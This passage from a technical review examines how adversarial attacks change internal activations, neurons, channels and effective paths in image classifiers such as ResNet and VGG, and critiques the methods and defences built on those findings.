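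These counts would be easier to interpret with a control, because NMF gives somewhat different concepts whenever the images change. Even two sets of clean fire truck images would match imperfectly. The ordering of the attacks is more informative than the number of "changed" concepts because it agrees with the cosine similarities. *Analysing adversarial attacks with linear probing*, which reports preliminary experiments, avoids the matching problem by training fixed detectors for simple concepts such as colour. In models based on CLIP, a system trained on pairs of images and captions, attacks changed these detectors' outputs only in later layers.

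### How many directions a perturbation needs

The next step was to analyse the change itself instead of the activations before and after it. If $f_{\to L}$ is the part of the network up to layer $L$, then a pixel perturbation $\delta$ produces the latent perturbation

$$\tilde\delta = f_{\to L}(x+\delta) - f_{\to L}(x).$$

A perturbation here is the attacked feature maps minus the clean ones. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the perturbations vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. A layer with 512 filters has 512 such components. If the perturbations varied equally in every direction, it would take 256 components to cover half of the variance.

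Mikriukov and colleagues report the share of components needed. Multiplying by the number of filters gives the counts in brackets.

| Network | Filters | 50% of variance, BIM | 90%, BIM | 90%, C&W | 90%, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 512 | 8.5% (44) | 53.1% (272) | 47.4% (243) | 19.6% (100) |
| SqueezeNet | 512 | 8.9% (46) | 53.2% (272) | 53.9% (276) | 25.8% (132) |
| MobileNet | 960 | 3.7% (36) | 35.6% (342) | 26.5% (254) | 17.9% (172) |
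| ResNet-18 | 512 | 11.5% (59) | 58.3% (298) | 52.8% (270) | 32.1% (164) |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 2.6% (53) | 23.8% (487) | 12.1% (248) | 7.6% (156) |

The PGD figures are nearly the same as those for BIM. A few dozen components cover half of the variance, which is consistent with Mikriukov and colleagues' conclusion that a perturbation consists of "few meaningful directions". But covering 90% of the variance takes hundreds of components.

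Most of the apparent difference between architectures is a difference in layer width. ResNet-50 stands out when components are reported as a percentage of layer width, but not when they are counted. Under BIM, half of the variance takes 53 components in ResNet-50 and 59 in ResNet-18, though the percentages differ by a factor of more than four. Reaching 90% takes more components in ResNet-50 than in any other network. Under C&W, it takes between 243 and 276 on average in all five networks, although C&W results vary a lot between class pairs in the two widest.

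The patch attack needs the fewest components in every network. This is unsurprising, because all the images in this test carry patches aimed at the same class, whereas BIM, PGD and C&W compute a new perturbation for each image.

The numbers are hard to judge for two reasons. PCA subtracts the average first, so it would not count a shift that an attack applied equally to every activation vector. The analysis may therefore miss part of the simplest shared direction. It also does not compare the results with noise, or with the ordinary differences between clean images, which may be just as concentrated.

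Later research on pixel space has added some of the missing evidence. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) argues that perturbations should occupy few directions there too. To a first approximation, a network with $C$ classes responds to small changes only along the $C$ gradients of its scores, so the useful part of a perturbation has at most $C$ dimensions. But those gradients differ between images, so the limit applies to one image at a time. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), removing the part of each perturbation that lay in a small set of directions, calculated from the network's structure, cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%. Removing the same number of random directions, the kind of control that the PCA analysis lacks, cut it only to 25.42%.

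### Reproducing an attack with one component

A direction can explain much of the variance without much affecting the network's answer, so Mikriukov and colleagues tested the effect directly. They applied NMF to the latent perturbations, after setting all decreases in activation to zero because NMF can't handle negative numbers. They extracted three components per attack and scaled each to a unit vector $m_i$.

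They then took the clean activations $\tilde x = f_{\to L}(x)$ and changed them inside the network, leaving the image alone. One version added a growing share $\gamma$ of the whole latent perturbation, and the other added only the part that lies along a single component:

$$\tilde x + \gamma\,\tilde\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde x + \gamma\,(\tilde\delta\cdot m_i)\,m_i .$$

The remaining layers turned the result into class probabilities. At $\gamma = 0$ these were the probabilities for the clean image, and at $\gamma = 1$ the activations contained either the full perturbation or the full component.

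In a small example with three channels, the clean activations are (4, 1, 1) and the attacked ones are (2, 5, 2), so $\tilde\delta$ is (−2, 4, 1). The first channel is the score for "pickup truck" and the second is the score for "banana". Adding $\gamma$ times the whole perturbation gives scores of $4-2\gamma$ and $1+4\gamma$, so "banana" takes the lead once $\gamma$ passes 0.5. If NMF finds the component (0, 1, 0), the pickup score stays at 4 and the banana score is still $1+4\gamma$, so "banana" still takes the lead, but only once $\gamma$ passes 0.75.

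The real networks behaved in much the same way. For pickup trucks attacked towards "banana", the full BIM and PGD perturbations brought the probability of "banana" close to 1 by $\gamma = 1$. The C&W perturbation raised it less by that point, but raised it further when $\gamma$ exceeded 1. In every case Mikriukov and colleagues plot, at least one component, and often two, was enough to raise the target class's probability and lower the original's, although more slowly than the full perturbation. The third component usually raised the original class's probability. The researchers suspect that this comes from discarding the decreases. PCA components had similar but weaker effects.

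One direction in a late layer can be enough to reproduce the attack's effect on the answer, but it isn't clear how special that direction is. In ResNet-50, the layer they used comes just before the final pooling step and linear classifier, so any large enough move along a direction that counts towards "banana" will produce that answer. That presumably includes the direction from the average pickup truck to the average real banana. The test also changes the activations directly, so it doesn't establish that an attacker could alter the pixels to move the activations along that direction alone.

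### Components for the same target class

The final experiment used cosine similarity to compare the components of different attacks. For a given pair of original and target classes, components from BIM, PGD and C&W often pointed in similar directions. Components from the patch attack were the most distinct, but some still grouped with those from the other attacks.

Mikriukov and colleagues then pooled the directions from every attack on ResNet-50 that targeted "taxi", 63 in total (seven original classes × three attacks × three components). Among these were two large groups of about 20 and several small groups of about three. The large groups contained directions from attacks on vehicles, animals and fruit. The researchers report at least one large group for the other targets and networks too.

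There are 21 combinations of original class and attack, so a group of about 20 could hold one component from nearly every combination. A group of three could be a single component that BIM, PGD and C&W share for one original class. If so, two of the three components depend on the target class and the third on the original class, which would fit the finding that the third usually supports the original class.

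This agrees with Su and colleagues' result that the average attacked image ends up in the direction of its target class's mean. But the method favours directions that depend on the target. An attack from "zebra" to "taxi" raises some activations and lowers others, and the lowered ones probably include many that help identify zebras. The method sets these decreases to zero before the comparison, which removes much of what would distinguish zebras from oranges.

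The published heatmaps of this kind also keep the target class fixed, so they show that attacks towards "taxi" resemble each other, but not that they differ from attacks towards "banana". NMF directions have no negative entries, so, as with raw activations, channels that respond to almost any attack would make all the directions look alike. A much stronger test of how specific the directions are would compare them across target classes and include decreases in activation. Even that test would not settle whether the directions are features the network has learned for the target class or a by-product of features that overlap in the same layer.

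In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) designed attacks that break a rule linking concepts to a class, such as "red and octagonal means stop sign". Adversarial training on these attacks made networks about as robust as training on standard attacks did, and reduced their reliance on misleading cues more.

### What the architecture comparisons cannot separate

These curves may not be a reliable basis for ranking architectures. Mikriukov and colleagues write that the snowball effect is stronger in deeper networks with more nonlinear layers. That may be true, but the two networks with the lowest similarity, ResNet-50 and MobileNet, also had the widest layers in the analysis of components, with 2,048 and 960 filters against 512 in the other three. Even ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 differ in width and block design as well as depth.

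Pooling also affects how steady a channel looks. If an attack changes a channel by the same amount at 16 positions, but up or down at random, the average of the 16 changes is typically about a quarter as large as each one. The channel will therefore look steadier when measured after pooling than just before it. If the attack raises the channel at every position, pooling removes none of the change. Yoon and colleagues took some measurements after pooling and others before it, and VGG-19 has three fully connected layers where most of the other networks have one.

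The choice of layers also affects the comparison of directions. Mikriukov and colleagues chose each network's layer by inspecting the extracted concepts. They used the first block of the last stage in ResNet-18 and the last block of the last stage in ResNet-50. Rothauge and colleagues saw the attack jump in size towards the end of a stage, so the two positions are not equivalent.

Attack strength is the hardest factor to equalise. Two attacks with the same pixel limit can differ in strength, because BIM and PGD will push further past the decision boundary in a network that they fool in fewer steps. The attack's objective also matters. *FDA* (2019) introduced an attack on the features themselves, which changed the intermediate layers of PNASNet, a convolutional network, far more than standard attacks did. As with Fort and Lakshminarayanan's attacks on single layers, the depth curve depends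 on both the network and the attack.

In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) built networks that filter out the noise adversarial images cause in feature maps. They could easily see this noise, but found it hard to compare noise levels between models because adding a single filtering block and retraining the network tended to change the size and distribution of all its features.

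The best-matched comparison so far comes from Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*. They applied one measure to ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-11 and VGG-13 on three datasets, under FGSM, PGD, C&W and AutoAttack (a standard combination of four attacks). For layer $k$ with $D_k$ elements, they calculated the squared change per element and its growth from one measuring point to the next:

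$$d_k = \frac{\|z_k(x')-z_k(x)\|^2}{D_k}, \qquad A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k+\varepsilon},$$

where $z_k$ is the activation vector, $x'$ the attacked image and $\varepsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They also measured the growth under random crops, flips and noise, and set a limit at each step of three standard deviations above the average. Only 3.57% of these harmless changes exceeded the limit anywhere in the network, compared with 87.51% of the attacks.

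The growth was concentrated in a few places. On average, the largest $A_k$ made up about 70% of the sum of all $A_k$. This share somewhat overstates the concentration, because growth multiplies from layer to layer. For example, if the growth factors are 10, 2, 2 and 2, the largest is 62.5% of their sum but only 53% of the total growth on a logarithmic scale.

The place where the largest growth most often occurred depended on the dataset and the type of network:

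| Dataset | ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | VGG-11 and VGG-13 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Last features to class scores | Last features to class scores |
| CIFAR-100 | Third to fourth stage | Fourth to fifth block |
| ImageNet | Third to fourth stage | Image to first block |

These locations still depend partly on scale, since a step into a layer with larger activations counts as growth. That may be why, on ImageNet, the VGG networks show their largest growth at the first step, from pixel values to activations. But the two networks in each pair share this scaling problem, and on all three datasets the location was the same in both, despite the deeper network's extra layers.

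## Which neurons and channels attacks change at each depth

Distances and growth factors describe a whole layer at once, so the same distance can result from slight changes in all its neurons or large changes in a few. Zhang and colleagues measured each neuron separately and found that attacks towards different classes mostly disturb the same neurons in early layers and different neurons in late layers. It is harder to establish whether the neurons that change most also cause the wrong answer.

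### Neuron sensitivity

Take a neuron $m$ whose feature map $F_m$ has $D$ cells. Its sensitivity is the average absolute change per cell between $N$ clean images $x_i$ and their attacked versions $x_i'$:

$$\sigma_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{D}\,\|F_m(x_i)-F_m(x_i')\|_1 .$$

The $k$ neurons with the highest sensitivity values are the layer's sensitive neurons. The ranking favours neurons with large activations, because for the same relative change, a neuron with activations ten times as large gets ten times the sensitivity.

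To compare layers, Zhang and colleagues divide each change in activation by the size of the clean activation, which gives the sensitivity ratio. In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with PGD at 8/255, the ratio averaged 1.18 in the tenth convolutional layer and 1.88 in the thirteenth. In an adversarially trained VGG-16, it averaged 0.42 and 0.66 in the same layers.

After the thirteenth layer's ReLU, the ordinary network's ratio was 15.83. Neurons with activations near zero probably inflate this figure, because a small change from 0.01 to 0.21 gives a ratio of 20.

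### Attacks towards ten different classes

To compare targets, Zhang and colleagues used this VGG-16 and a ResNet-18 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. The targets were the ten CIFAR-10 classes and ten random ImageNet classes, such as "goldfish" and "teapot". For each target, they attacked images from all the other classes with PGD, kept the successful attacks and listed the most sensitive neurons in each layer, which gave ten lists $\Omega^1, \dots, \Omega^{10}$ per layer.

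The total Jaccard index is the share of all listed neurons that appear on every list:

$$J = \frac{|\Omega^1 \cap \dots \cap \Omega^{10}|}{|\Omega^1 \cup \dots \cup \Omega^{10}|}.$$

The index can be low even when the attacks have neurons in common. Suppose there are only three targets, with four neurons listed for each. In an early layer the lists might be {3, 7, 12, 20}, {3, 7, 12, 31} and {3, 7, 12, 20}. Three neurons are on every list and five are on at least one, so the index is 0.6. In a late layer the lists might be {3, 7, 12, 20}, {3, 7, 40, 41} and {12, 20, 40, 41}. Every pair of lists shares two neurons, but no neuron is on all three, so the index is 0.

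The second measure compares the lists in pairs and takes their order into account. The Levenshtein distance $\omega(a,b)$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns list $a$ into list $b$, and the similarity is

$$S(a,b) = 1 - \frac{\omega(a,b)}{|a|+|b|}.$$

The lists (3, 7, 12, 20) and (7, 3, 12, 20) contain the same neurons but are two edits apart, so their similarity is 0.75. Two lists of equal length can't score below 0.5 by this formula, because turning one into the other takes at most one edit per entry. But Zhang and colleagues report a score of 0.46 in a related test, so they probably counted each replacement as two edits, which lowers the minimum to zero.

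On both datasets, the ten lists were very similar in early layers and differed a lot in late ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that early layers respond to edges and textures that all classes share, while late layers respond to features of particular classes. This agrees with Mikriukov and colleagues' finding that activation changes in late layers depend mostly on the target class.

Part of the pairwise similarity in early layers could be due to chance. The first layers of VGG-16 have 64 neurons and the last have 512. If each list holds 20 neurons, two random lists share about six in the small layers and fewer than one in the large ones. Chance can't explain a high total Jaccard index, since ten random lists would almost never all share a neuron. But some early neurons may react strongly to any change in the image, and the overlap test doesn't include a comparison with random noise that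 could rule this out.

### Sensitive neurons and the network's answer

In the penultimate layer, a neuron's contribution to the target class's score is its activation multiplied by the classifier's weight for that class. Zhang and colleagues ranked the neurons by contribution and by sensitivity, then compared the two rankings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.43 over the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Sensitive neurons therefore tend to contribute more, with many exceptions. Part of this moderate correlation arises because a neuron with large activations can easily rank high on both lists.

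They also multiplied the outputs of the most sensitive 10% of neurons in VGG-16 by a factor below 1. At 0.95, the network was more accurate under attack than when they weakened the same number of other neurons, and clean accuracy was about the same in both cases. At around 0.7, clean accuracy collapsed, while weakening the other neurons had little effect. The network therefore relies on the neurons that attacks disturb most to classify ordinary images, and switching them off is not a defence.

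Holding them steady might work better. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to adversarial training:

$$L = L_{adv} + \lambda \sum_{l}\sum_{m \in \Omega_l} \frac{1}{D}\,\|F_m(x)-F_m(x')\|_1 .$$

It resembles Dong and colleagues' consistency loss, but covers several layers and only the most sensitive 10% of neurons in each. For VGG-16, they retrained the eighth to thirteenth convolutional layers and left the earlier ones fixed.

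| Training of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 85.1% | 37.4% | 13.4% |
| Penalty on all neurons | 85.2% | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| Penalty on a random 10% | 83.5% | 35.5% | 13.8% |
| Penalty on the most sensitive 10% | 86.0% | 39.6% | 15.3% |

The choice of neurons matters, but the gain over plain adversarial training is only about two percentage points. On the ImageNet classes, accuracy under PGD rose from 11.4% to 13.0%. The comparison with all neurons may also be uneven, because the penalty is a sum and including ten times as many neurons makes it much larger unless $\lambda$ is lowered to match.

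The early neurons stayed as sensitive as before because their weights were fixed, so a network can become more accurate under attack without steadier early layers. This seems to conflict with Siddiqui and Breuel's conclusion that retraining only the later layers is not enough, though the two studies may have defined early and late layers differently.

The idea of repairing a few sensitive neurons has since spread to networks that process graphs. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that attacks affect only a small portion of the neurons in these networks, but it measures changes in weights, not activations.

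### Channels for and against the true class

Sensitivity has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a neuron became more or less active. In *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) directly compared average activations in the 512 channels of the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. A channel supports a class if the final classifier gives it a positive weight for that class, and counts against the class if the weight is negative.

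For each class, Yan and colleagues calculated two profiles across the channels. The mean magnitude is a channel's average activation over all test images of the class. The activation frequency is the share of those images on which the channel exceeds 1% of the largest activation among all channels. Suppose the largest activation in a layer is 10. If one channel has an activation of 1 on each of ten images, and another has 10 on one image and 0 on the rest, both have a mean of 1, but their frequencies are 100% and 10%, respectively.

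They then sorted the channels by their weight for the true class. In the ordinary network, clean images activated the supporting channels strongly and often, while adversarial images amplified the channels that count against the true class. For example, with weights of +1 and −1, a change in activations from (5, 1) to (3, 4) lowers the class's score from 4 to −1, and the opposing channel accounts for 3 of the 5 points lost.

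Adversarial training brought the activation profiles of clean and adversarial images closer together, but adversarial images still produced much higher activations in roughly the last 150 channels of the sorted order. The adversarially trained network classified 46.6% of PGD images correctly, while the ordinary network classified none correctly.

The results also varied by class, with accuracy under attack at 69.0% for automobiles and 16.7% for cats. The most active channels for automobiles were generally those with the largest weights, while for cats they were those ranked about 26th to 125th by weight, which support the class less. Yan and colleagues suspect that this mismatch makes cats easier to attack. Two classes are too few to establish that, and cats may be vulnerable simply because they resemble dogs.

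### Does aligning the profiles make a network robust?

CIFS (channel-wise importance-based feature selection) rescales channels inside the network. A small extra classifier makes a preliminary prediction from a layer's activations. The method then calculates how much each channel supports the two highest-scoring classes and rescales it accordingly, multiplying channels that count against those classes by a factor near zero. It uses two classes because the true class is among the top two for 71.7% of images attacked with PGD but ranks first for only 46.6%.

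When the factors only switched off opposing channels, accuracy under PGD rose from 46.64% to 49.87%. When the factors also grew with a channel's support, accuracy reached 51.23%, and accuracy on attacked cat images rose from 16.7% to 22.3%. The test was reasonably demanding because Yan and colleagues let the attacker target the extra classifiers as well as the final output.

Much of the improvement disappears, however, when each network is tested at its best point in training instead of at the end. These are the accuracies under 100 steps of PGD:

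| Network | End of training, without CIFS | End of training, with CIFS | Best point, without CIFS | Best point, with CIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 44.72% | 48.70% | 49.47% | 49.76% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 47.08% | 51.51% | 54.17% | 52.03% |

CIFS therefore mainly prevents the decline that occurs when adversarial training overfits its training images. With TRADES, it reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy from 48.83% to 43.65%. The misaligned profiles show how attacks change the last layer, but these results are weak evidence that correcting the profiles makes a network much harder to fool.

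A later study, *Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks Using Element-Wise Activation Scaling* (2022), casts doubt on alignment. It rescales each cell of a feature map separately and reports large gains in accuracy under attack, even though the clean and adversarial profiles become less alike. These gains should be treated with caution, because a ResNet-18 modified this way classified 82.35% of images correctly under C&W but only 65.78% under single-step FGSM. When a crude attack like FGSM lowers accuracy more than a careful one like C&W, the defence has often just made the gradients less useful to the attacker.

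CAS is an earlier method that also rescales channels using extra classifiers. Yan and colleagues measured its accuracy at 88.24% when the attack ignored those classifiers, higher than its accuracy on clean images. When they aimed the attack at one of the classifiers, accuracy fell to 43.22%, below that of the unmodified network.

### Neurons relevant to a class with and without an attack

Profiles of the last layer leave out the rest of the network. Granda, Tuytelaars and Oramas (2020), in *Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve*, searched all the convolutional layers of a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with 3,272 neurons in total. They summarised each neuron's response to an image as one number, normalised the numbers within each layer, and looked for a sparse set of weights that predicts the class from them:

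$$\min_W \|X^T W - L^T\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to } \|w_j\|_1 \le \mu \text{ for every class } j.$$

The matrix $X$ holds the responses, $L$ holds the labels and $w_j$ is the column of $W$ for class $j$. The limit $\mu$ forces most weights to zero, and the neurons with non-zero weights count as relevant to the class. Granda and colleagues identified the relevant neurons once with clean images of a class and once with adversarial images that the network assigned to that class. Only 20 to 40 neurons per class were relevant in both cases.

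On these shared neurons alone, adversarial images were closer to the centre of their target class than images of other classes were. Randomly chosen neurons did not separate the groups. So a small part of the network is enough to show the movement towards the target class that Su and colleagues found using whole layers.

The shared neurons help detect attacks, but so do other neurons. A detector that used only the shared neurons' activations and the predicted class was right 95.4% of the time for FGSM and 87.9% for C&W. With neurons relevant in only one of the two conditions, it was right 91.5% and 87.3% of the time. Many sets of neurons seem to carry similar information. A sparse regression picks one set that predicts the class, but this doesn't show that the network relies on that set. Granda and colleagues didn't test attacks that try to evade the detector, which they left to future work.

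*NCCR* (2025) starts from a similar observation, that images with the same label activate mostly the same neurons, and measures robustness by how the set of activated neurons changes.

### Two neurons that respond to wheels

*Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) ranks neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by how much an attack changes the product of activation and classifier weight. For photographs of planes that PGD made the network classify as "car", neurons 476 and 214 were at the two ends of the ranking.

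In clean images of planes, neuron 476 is active around the wheels and tail, and neuron 214 is inactive. After the attack, neuron 476 becomes almost inactive, while neuron 214 becomes active around the wheels. In clean images of cars, neuron 214 responds to the wheels and neuron 476 doesn't, and an attack from "car" to "plane" reverses this. Li and colleagues infer that the attacked network still detects wheels, but through a neuron that counts towards the wrong class.

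They selected this pair because it changed so much, which means it illustrates the effect but doesn't show how common it is. Interpreting the two neurons as wheel detectors also relies on enlarged feature maps, which show only roughly where a neuron responds.

Neuron 403, another of their examples, is less convincing. It responds to the face in clean images of cats and to the feet in cat images that the network mistakes for dogs, but its activation multiplied by the weight hardly changes. Li and colleagues think this shift partly explains the error. But the network averages each feature map over all positions before the final classifier, so moving a response from face to feet can't change the answer by itself. Neuron 403 could be highly sensitive by Zhang and colleagues' cell-by-cell measure while contributing little to the mistake.

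### Are the interpretable neurons the sensitive ones?

Attacks that weaken the true class's neurons and strengthen the target's have what Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, call a promotion-suppression effect. They first measured it in the image. They removed the perturbation from one small region $i$ at a time, and recorded how much that region had been lowering the true class's score ($d_{0,i}$) and raising the target's ($d_{t,i}$). The ratio

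$$r_i = \log_2\frac{d_{t,i}}{d_{0,i}}$$

is above 1 where promotion is more than twice as strong as suppression, and below −1 in the opposite case.

Suppressing the original class and promoting the target class both seem to matter. In one example, Xu and colleagues made a network classify an image of a flatworm as a "knot" while changing only the regions most important for recognising the flatworm. This restriction raised the maximum distortion the attack needed from 0.25 to 1.2, presumably because it could no longer change the regions that help promote "knot".

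One study tested whether the neurons in a ResNet-152 that match nameable concepts are also the most sensitive to attack. It measured a neuron's sensitivity by how much the positions of its top 5% of activations changed under an untargeted PGD attack. It then compared the 10 to 100 most sensitive neurons in each of four layers with random groups of the same size. In most comparisons, the sensitive neurons matched concepts significantly better than the random groups did, and the link was stronger in the two deeper layers.

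Interpretable neurons are thus more sensitive than average, but the result doesn't show by how much. The interpretability score is also a mean over all concepts, so vague neurons can score higher than specific ones. With ten concepts, a neuron that overlaps 20% with one and not at all with the others scores 2%. A neuron that overlaps 3% with all ten scores 3%, although it is below the usual 4% threshold for each concept.

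In the last layer, an attack that changed the prediction from "table lamp" to "studio couch" weakened the response of lamp neurons and strengthened that of sofa neurons. Neurons in early layers reacted less predictably. For example, a neuron that detects blue kept responding when an attack changed the prediction from "airliner" to "seashore", perhaps because sky and sea are both blue.

Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, confirmed the pattern with averages over many images. In five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, they ranked neurons by their importance to each class, for example by how much the class's score falls when the neuron is switched off. Successful PGD attacks lowered the activations of neurons important to the true class, raised those of neurons important to the predicted class, and left the average activation of the others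 nearly unchanged. Unsuccessful attacks lowered activations in all the groups.

The other neurons may have changed even though their average change is near zero, because rises and falls cancel out in an average. Zhang and colleagues' measure would count both.

Kulkarni and Weng used the finding to build a defence that first predicts a class and then keeps only the neurons important to that class. It raised accuracy under standard attacks on CIFAR-10 by 2.6 points on average. The average gain was 1.5 points under attacks designed specifically against it. The defence is limited because it keeps the wrong class's neurons when the first prediction is wrong.

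### Which changes cause the error

In a penultimate layer that feeds a linear classifier, one can calculate exactly how much each neuron contributes to a change of answer. If an attack moves neuron $k$'s average activation from $a_k$ to $a_k'$, and the classifier's weights for that neuron are $w_{y,k}$ for the true class $y$ and $w_{t,k}$ for the target $t$, the change shifts the balance from $y$ to $t$ by

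$$(w_{t,k}-w_{y,k})\,(a_k'-a_k).$$

A neuron that changes by 10 but has equal weights for both classes contributes nothing to the difference between their scores, while one that changes by 2 and has weights that differ by 3 contributes 6. Ranking neurons by sensitivity still puts the first far above the second.

Earlier layers have no such simple formula, because everything after them also affects the outcome. Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations*, therefore intervened directly. They recorded a layer's channels for a clean image and for its attacked version, replaced a few clean channels with the attacked ones, and let the rest of the network finish:

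$$h^{\Phi}_k = \begin{cases} h'_k & \text{if } k \in \Phi \\ h_k & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $h_k$ and $h_k'$ are the activations of channel $k$ on the clean and attacked images, and $\Phi$ is the set of replaced channels. In the first layer of a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, replacing 3 of the 16 channels cut accuracy by 98%. Most other three-channel combinations had little effect. The same channels were the most damaging under AutoPGD, C&W and an attack that uses no gradients.

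This is stronger evidence of cause than a ranking by sensitivity, but it shows only that the three channels are sufficient to break the network. Testing whether they are also necessary would mean restoring them to their clean values and leaving the other 13 attacked. The method is also hard to extend to late layers, because 16 channels have 560 combinations of three, while 512 channels have more than 22 million.

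The most damaging channels in the first layer tended to have the largest weights, so they respond more strongly to almost any change in the image. That may be why Zhang and colleagues found the same early neurons on the lists for different targets. The first-layer neurons that change most may therefore be largely the same ones that do the damage, but in the last layer the two groups can differ because of the classifier's weights.

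## Overlap of active connections and gates between an attacked image and a class

A neuron's effect on the output depends on its outgoing connections as well as its activation. In *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019) traced the connections that contribute most to a prediction and compared them with the ones the network normally uses for the predicted class. When an attack makes a network misclassify an image as a truck, part of the truck score comes through connections that matter little for real trucks.

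### Tracing a prediction back to the image

The method is adapted from program profiling, which software engineers use to find which parts of the code run for a given input. Qiu and colleagues call the equivalent in a network the effective path, meaning the neurons and connections that account for most of the winning class's score. They count each cell of a feature map, rather than each whole filter, as a neuron, so a connection runs from one cell to another.

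The extraction starts at the output neuron $p$ of the predicted class. Its score $n_p$ is a sum of products, each an activation $n_k$ in the previous layer times a weight $w_{k,p}$. The method looks for the smallest set $K$ of connections with

$$\sum_{k \in K} n_k\, w_{k,p} \;\ge\; \theta\, n_p .$$

With $\theta = 0.5$, the usual setting, the method sorts the products from largest to smallest and keeps adding them to the selection until their sum reaches half the score. It then repeats this step for every neuron at the other end of a kept connection, layer by layer, back to the image. In a convolutional layer, only the cells under the filter are candidates. At a max-pooling step, the method keeps the largest input, and at a ResNet shortcut, it follows both routes.

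Suppose a photograph of a truck gets a truck score of 10, with neurons A, B, C and D contributing 6, 3, 2 and −1. The method keeps only A because A alone supplies more than half of the score. If A's value is 4, with 3 coming from neuron P and 1 from neuron Q, the method keeps only P for the same reason. The image's path then consists of the connections P→A and A→truck.

To get the path of a class, Qiu and colleagues merge the paths of all its correctly classified training images. If a second truck photograph has the path Q→A and A→truck, the class path contains P→A, Q→A and A→truck. They then measure what share of a new image's connections $S$ lies inside the class path $\tilde S_p$ of the predicted class:

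$$J_p = \frac{|S \cap \tilde S_p|}{|S|}.$$

Suppose the network labels an attacked image of a cat "truck", again with a score of 10, but with 4 from C, 3 from A, 2 from B and 1 from D. No single neuron reaches 5, so the method keeps C and A. If these lead back to R and Q, the path is R→C, C→truck, Q→A and A→truck. Two of its four connections are in the class path, so the similarity is 0.5.

The ordinary Jaccard index would be of little use here because a class path is much larger than an image path. If all 1,000 of an image's connections lay inside a class path of 100,000, the Jaccard index would be only 0.01, while the share of the image's connections that lie in the class path would be 1.

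### How distinct the class paths are

The measure works only if different classes have different paths. In LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, the paths of two classes have an average Jaccard index of about 0.5. The path for the digit 1 is the most distinctive, with an index of around 0.35 with the others, and the paths for 5 and 8 overlap most, at 0.6.

In *Ptolemy*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020) measured an average overlap between class paths of 37.6% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 61.2% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They attribute the difference to the datasets, since their ten random ImageNet classes had less in common than the ten CIFAR-10 classes. An attacked CIFAR-10 image can therefore overlap considerably with the wrong class's path just because the two classes share connections.

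On AlexNet, Gan and colleagues found that raising the threshold $\theta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 improved the AUC for detecting attacked images from 0.86 to 0.94, but raising it further to 0.9 lowered the AUC to 0.91. AUC is the share of clean–attacked pairs that a detector ranks correctly, and guessing gives 0.5. A low threshold misses relevant connections, while a high one includes so many that the paths of different classes become hard to tell apart.

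### Overlap with the first and second choice

Qiu and colleagues tested LeNet on MNIST, and AlexNet and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They used FGSM, BIM, C&W, DeepFool (which looks for the nearest decision boundary), JSMA (which changes only a few pixels) and adversarial patches. For ImageNet, they attacked only one test image per class to save computation.

In LeNet, nearly every clean test image had a similarity of 1 with its predicted class, and most attacked images had a lower similarity. In AlexNet, similarity was calculated separately for each layer, and attacked images again overlapped less than clean ones. The decline had nearly the same shape for every attack and was largest in the middle of the network, where the convolutional layers end and the fully connected layers begin. In ResNet-50, the decline was largest in the last several layers.

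Part of this depth pattern may come from how dense the paths are. The first convolutional layer of LeNet and the first two layers of ResNet-50 have dense paths. If a class path covers 60% of a layer's connections, even a random path would have a similarity of about 0.6 with it. An attack can lower the overlap further where the class path is sparse.

They also traced paths from the class with the second-highest score and compared them with that class's own path. Attacked images overlapped more with the class path than clean images did, because an attack often pushes the original class into second place. For an attacked cat labelled "truck", the second path then starts from "cat", and the network still computes the cat score through many of its usual connections because the image still contains a cat. For a clean cat, the second choice might be "dog", but the image contains no dog. The result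 fits the traces of the original class that Su and colleagues found in early layers. However, it depends on the original class still ranking near the top, which is less certain when an attack aims for an unlikely target.

Qiu and colleagues conclude from the low overlap with the first choice that attacks work through the "normally inactive path". "Inactive" is a little strong, because a connection can carry some signal in every truck photograph and still be missing from the class path if it is never among the largest contributors. The attack may therefore amplify connections that usually matter little, without switching on any that were silent.

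A comparison with clean images that the network misclassifies would also help. Their paths may overlap little with the predicted class's path too. If so, low overlap would be a sign of any poorly supported answer, not specifically of an attack.

### What path overlap misses

A linear detector that combines the first-choice and second-choice similarities reached an AUC of 0.92 to 0.95 for LeNet. For most untargeted attacks, it reached 0.85 to 0.86 for AlexNet and 0.88 to 0.89 for ResNet-50. Qiu and colleagues fitted the detector's weights on a tenth of the attacked images, and it also worked fairly well on kinds of attack left out of the fitting. Using only AlexNet's last three layers worked nearly as well as using all eight for every attack on real photographs.

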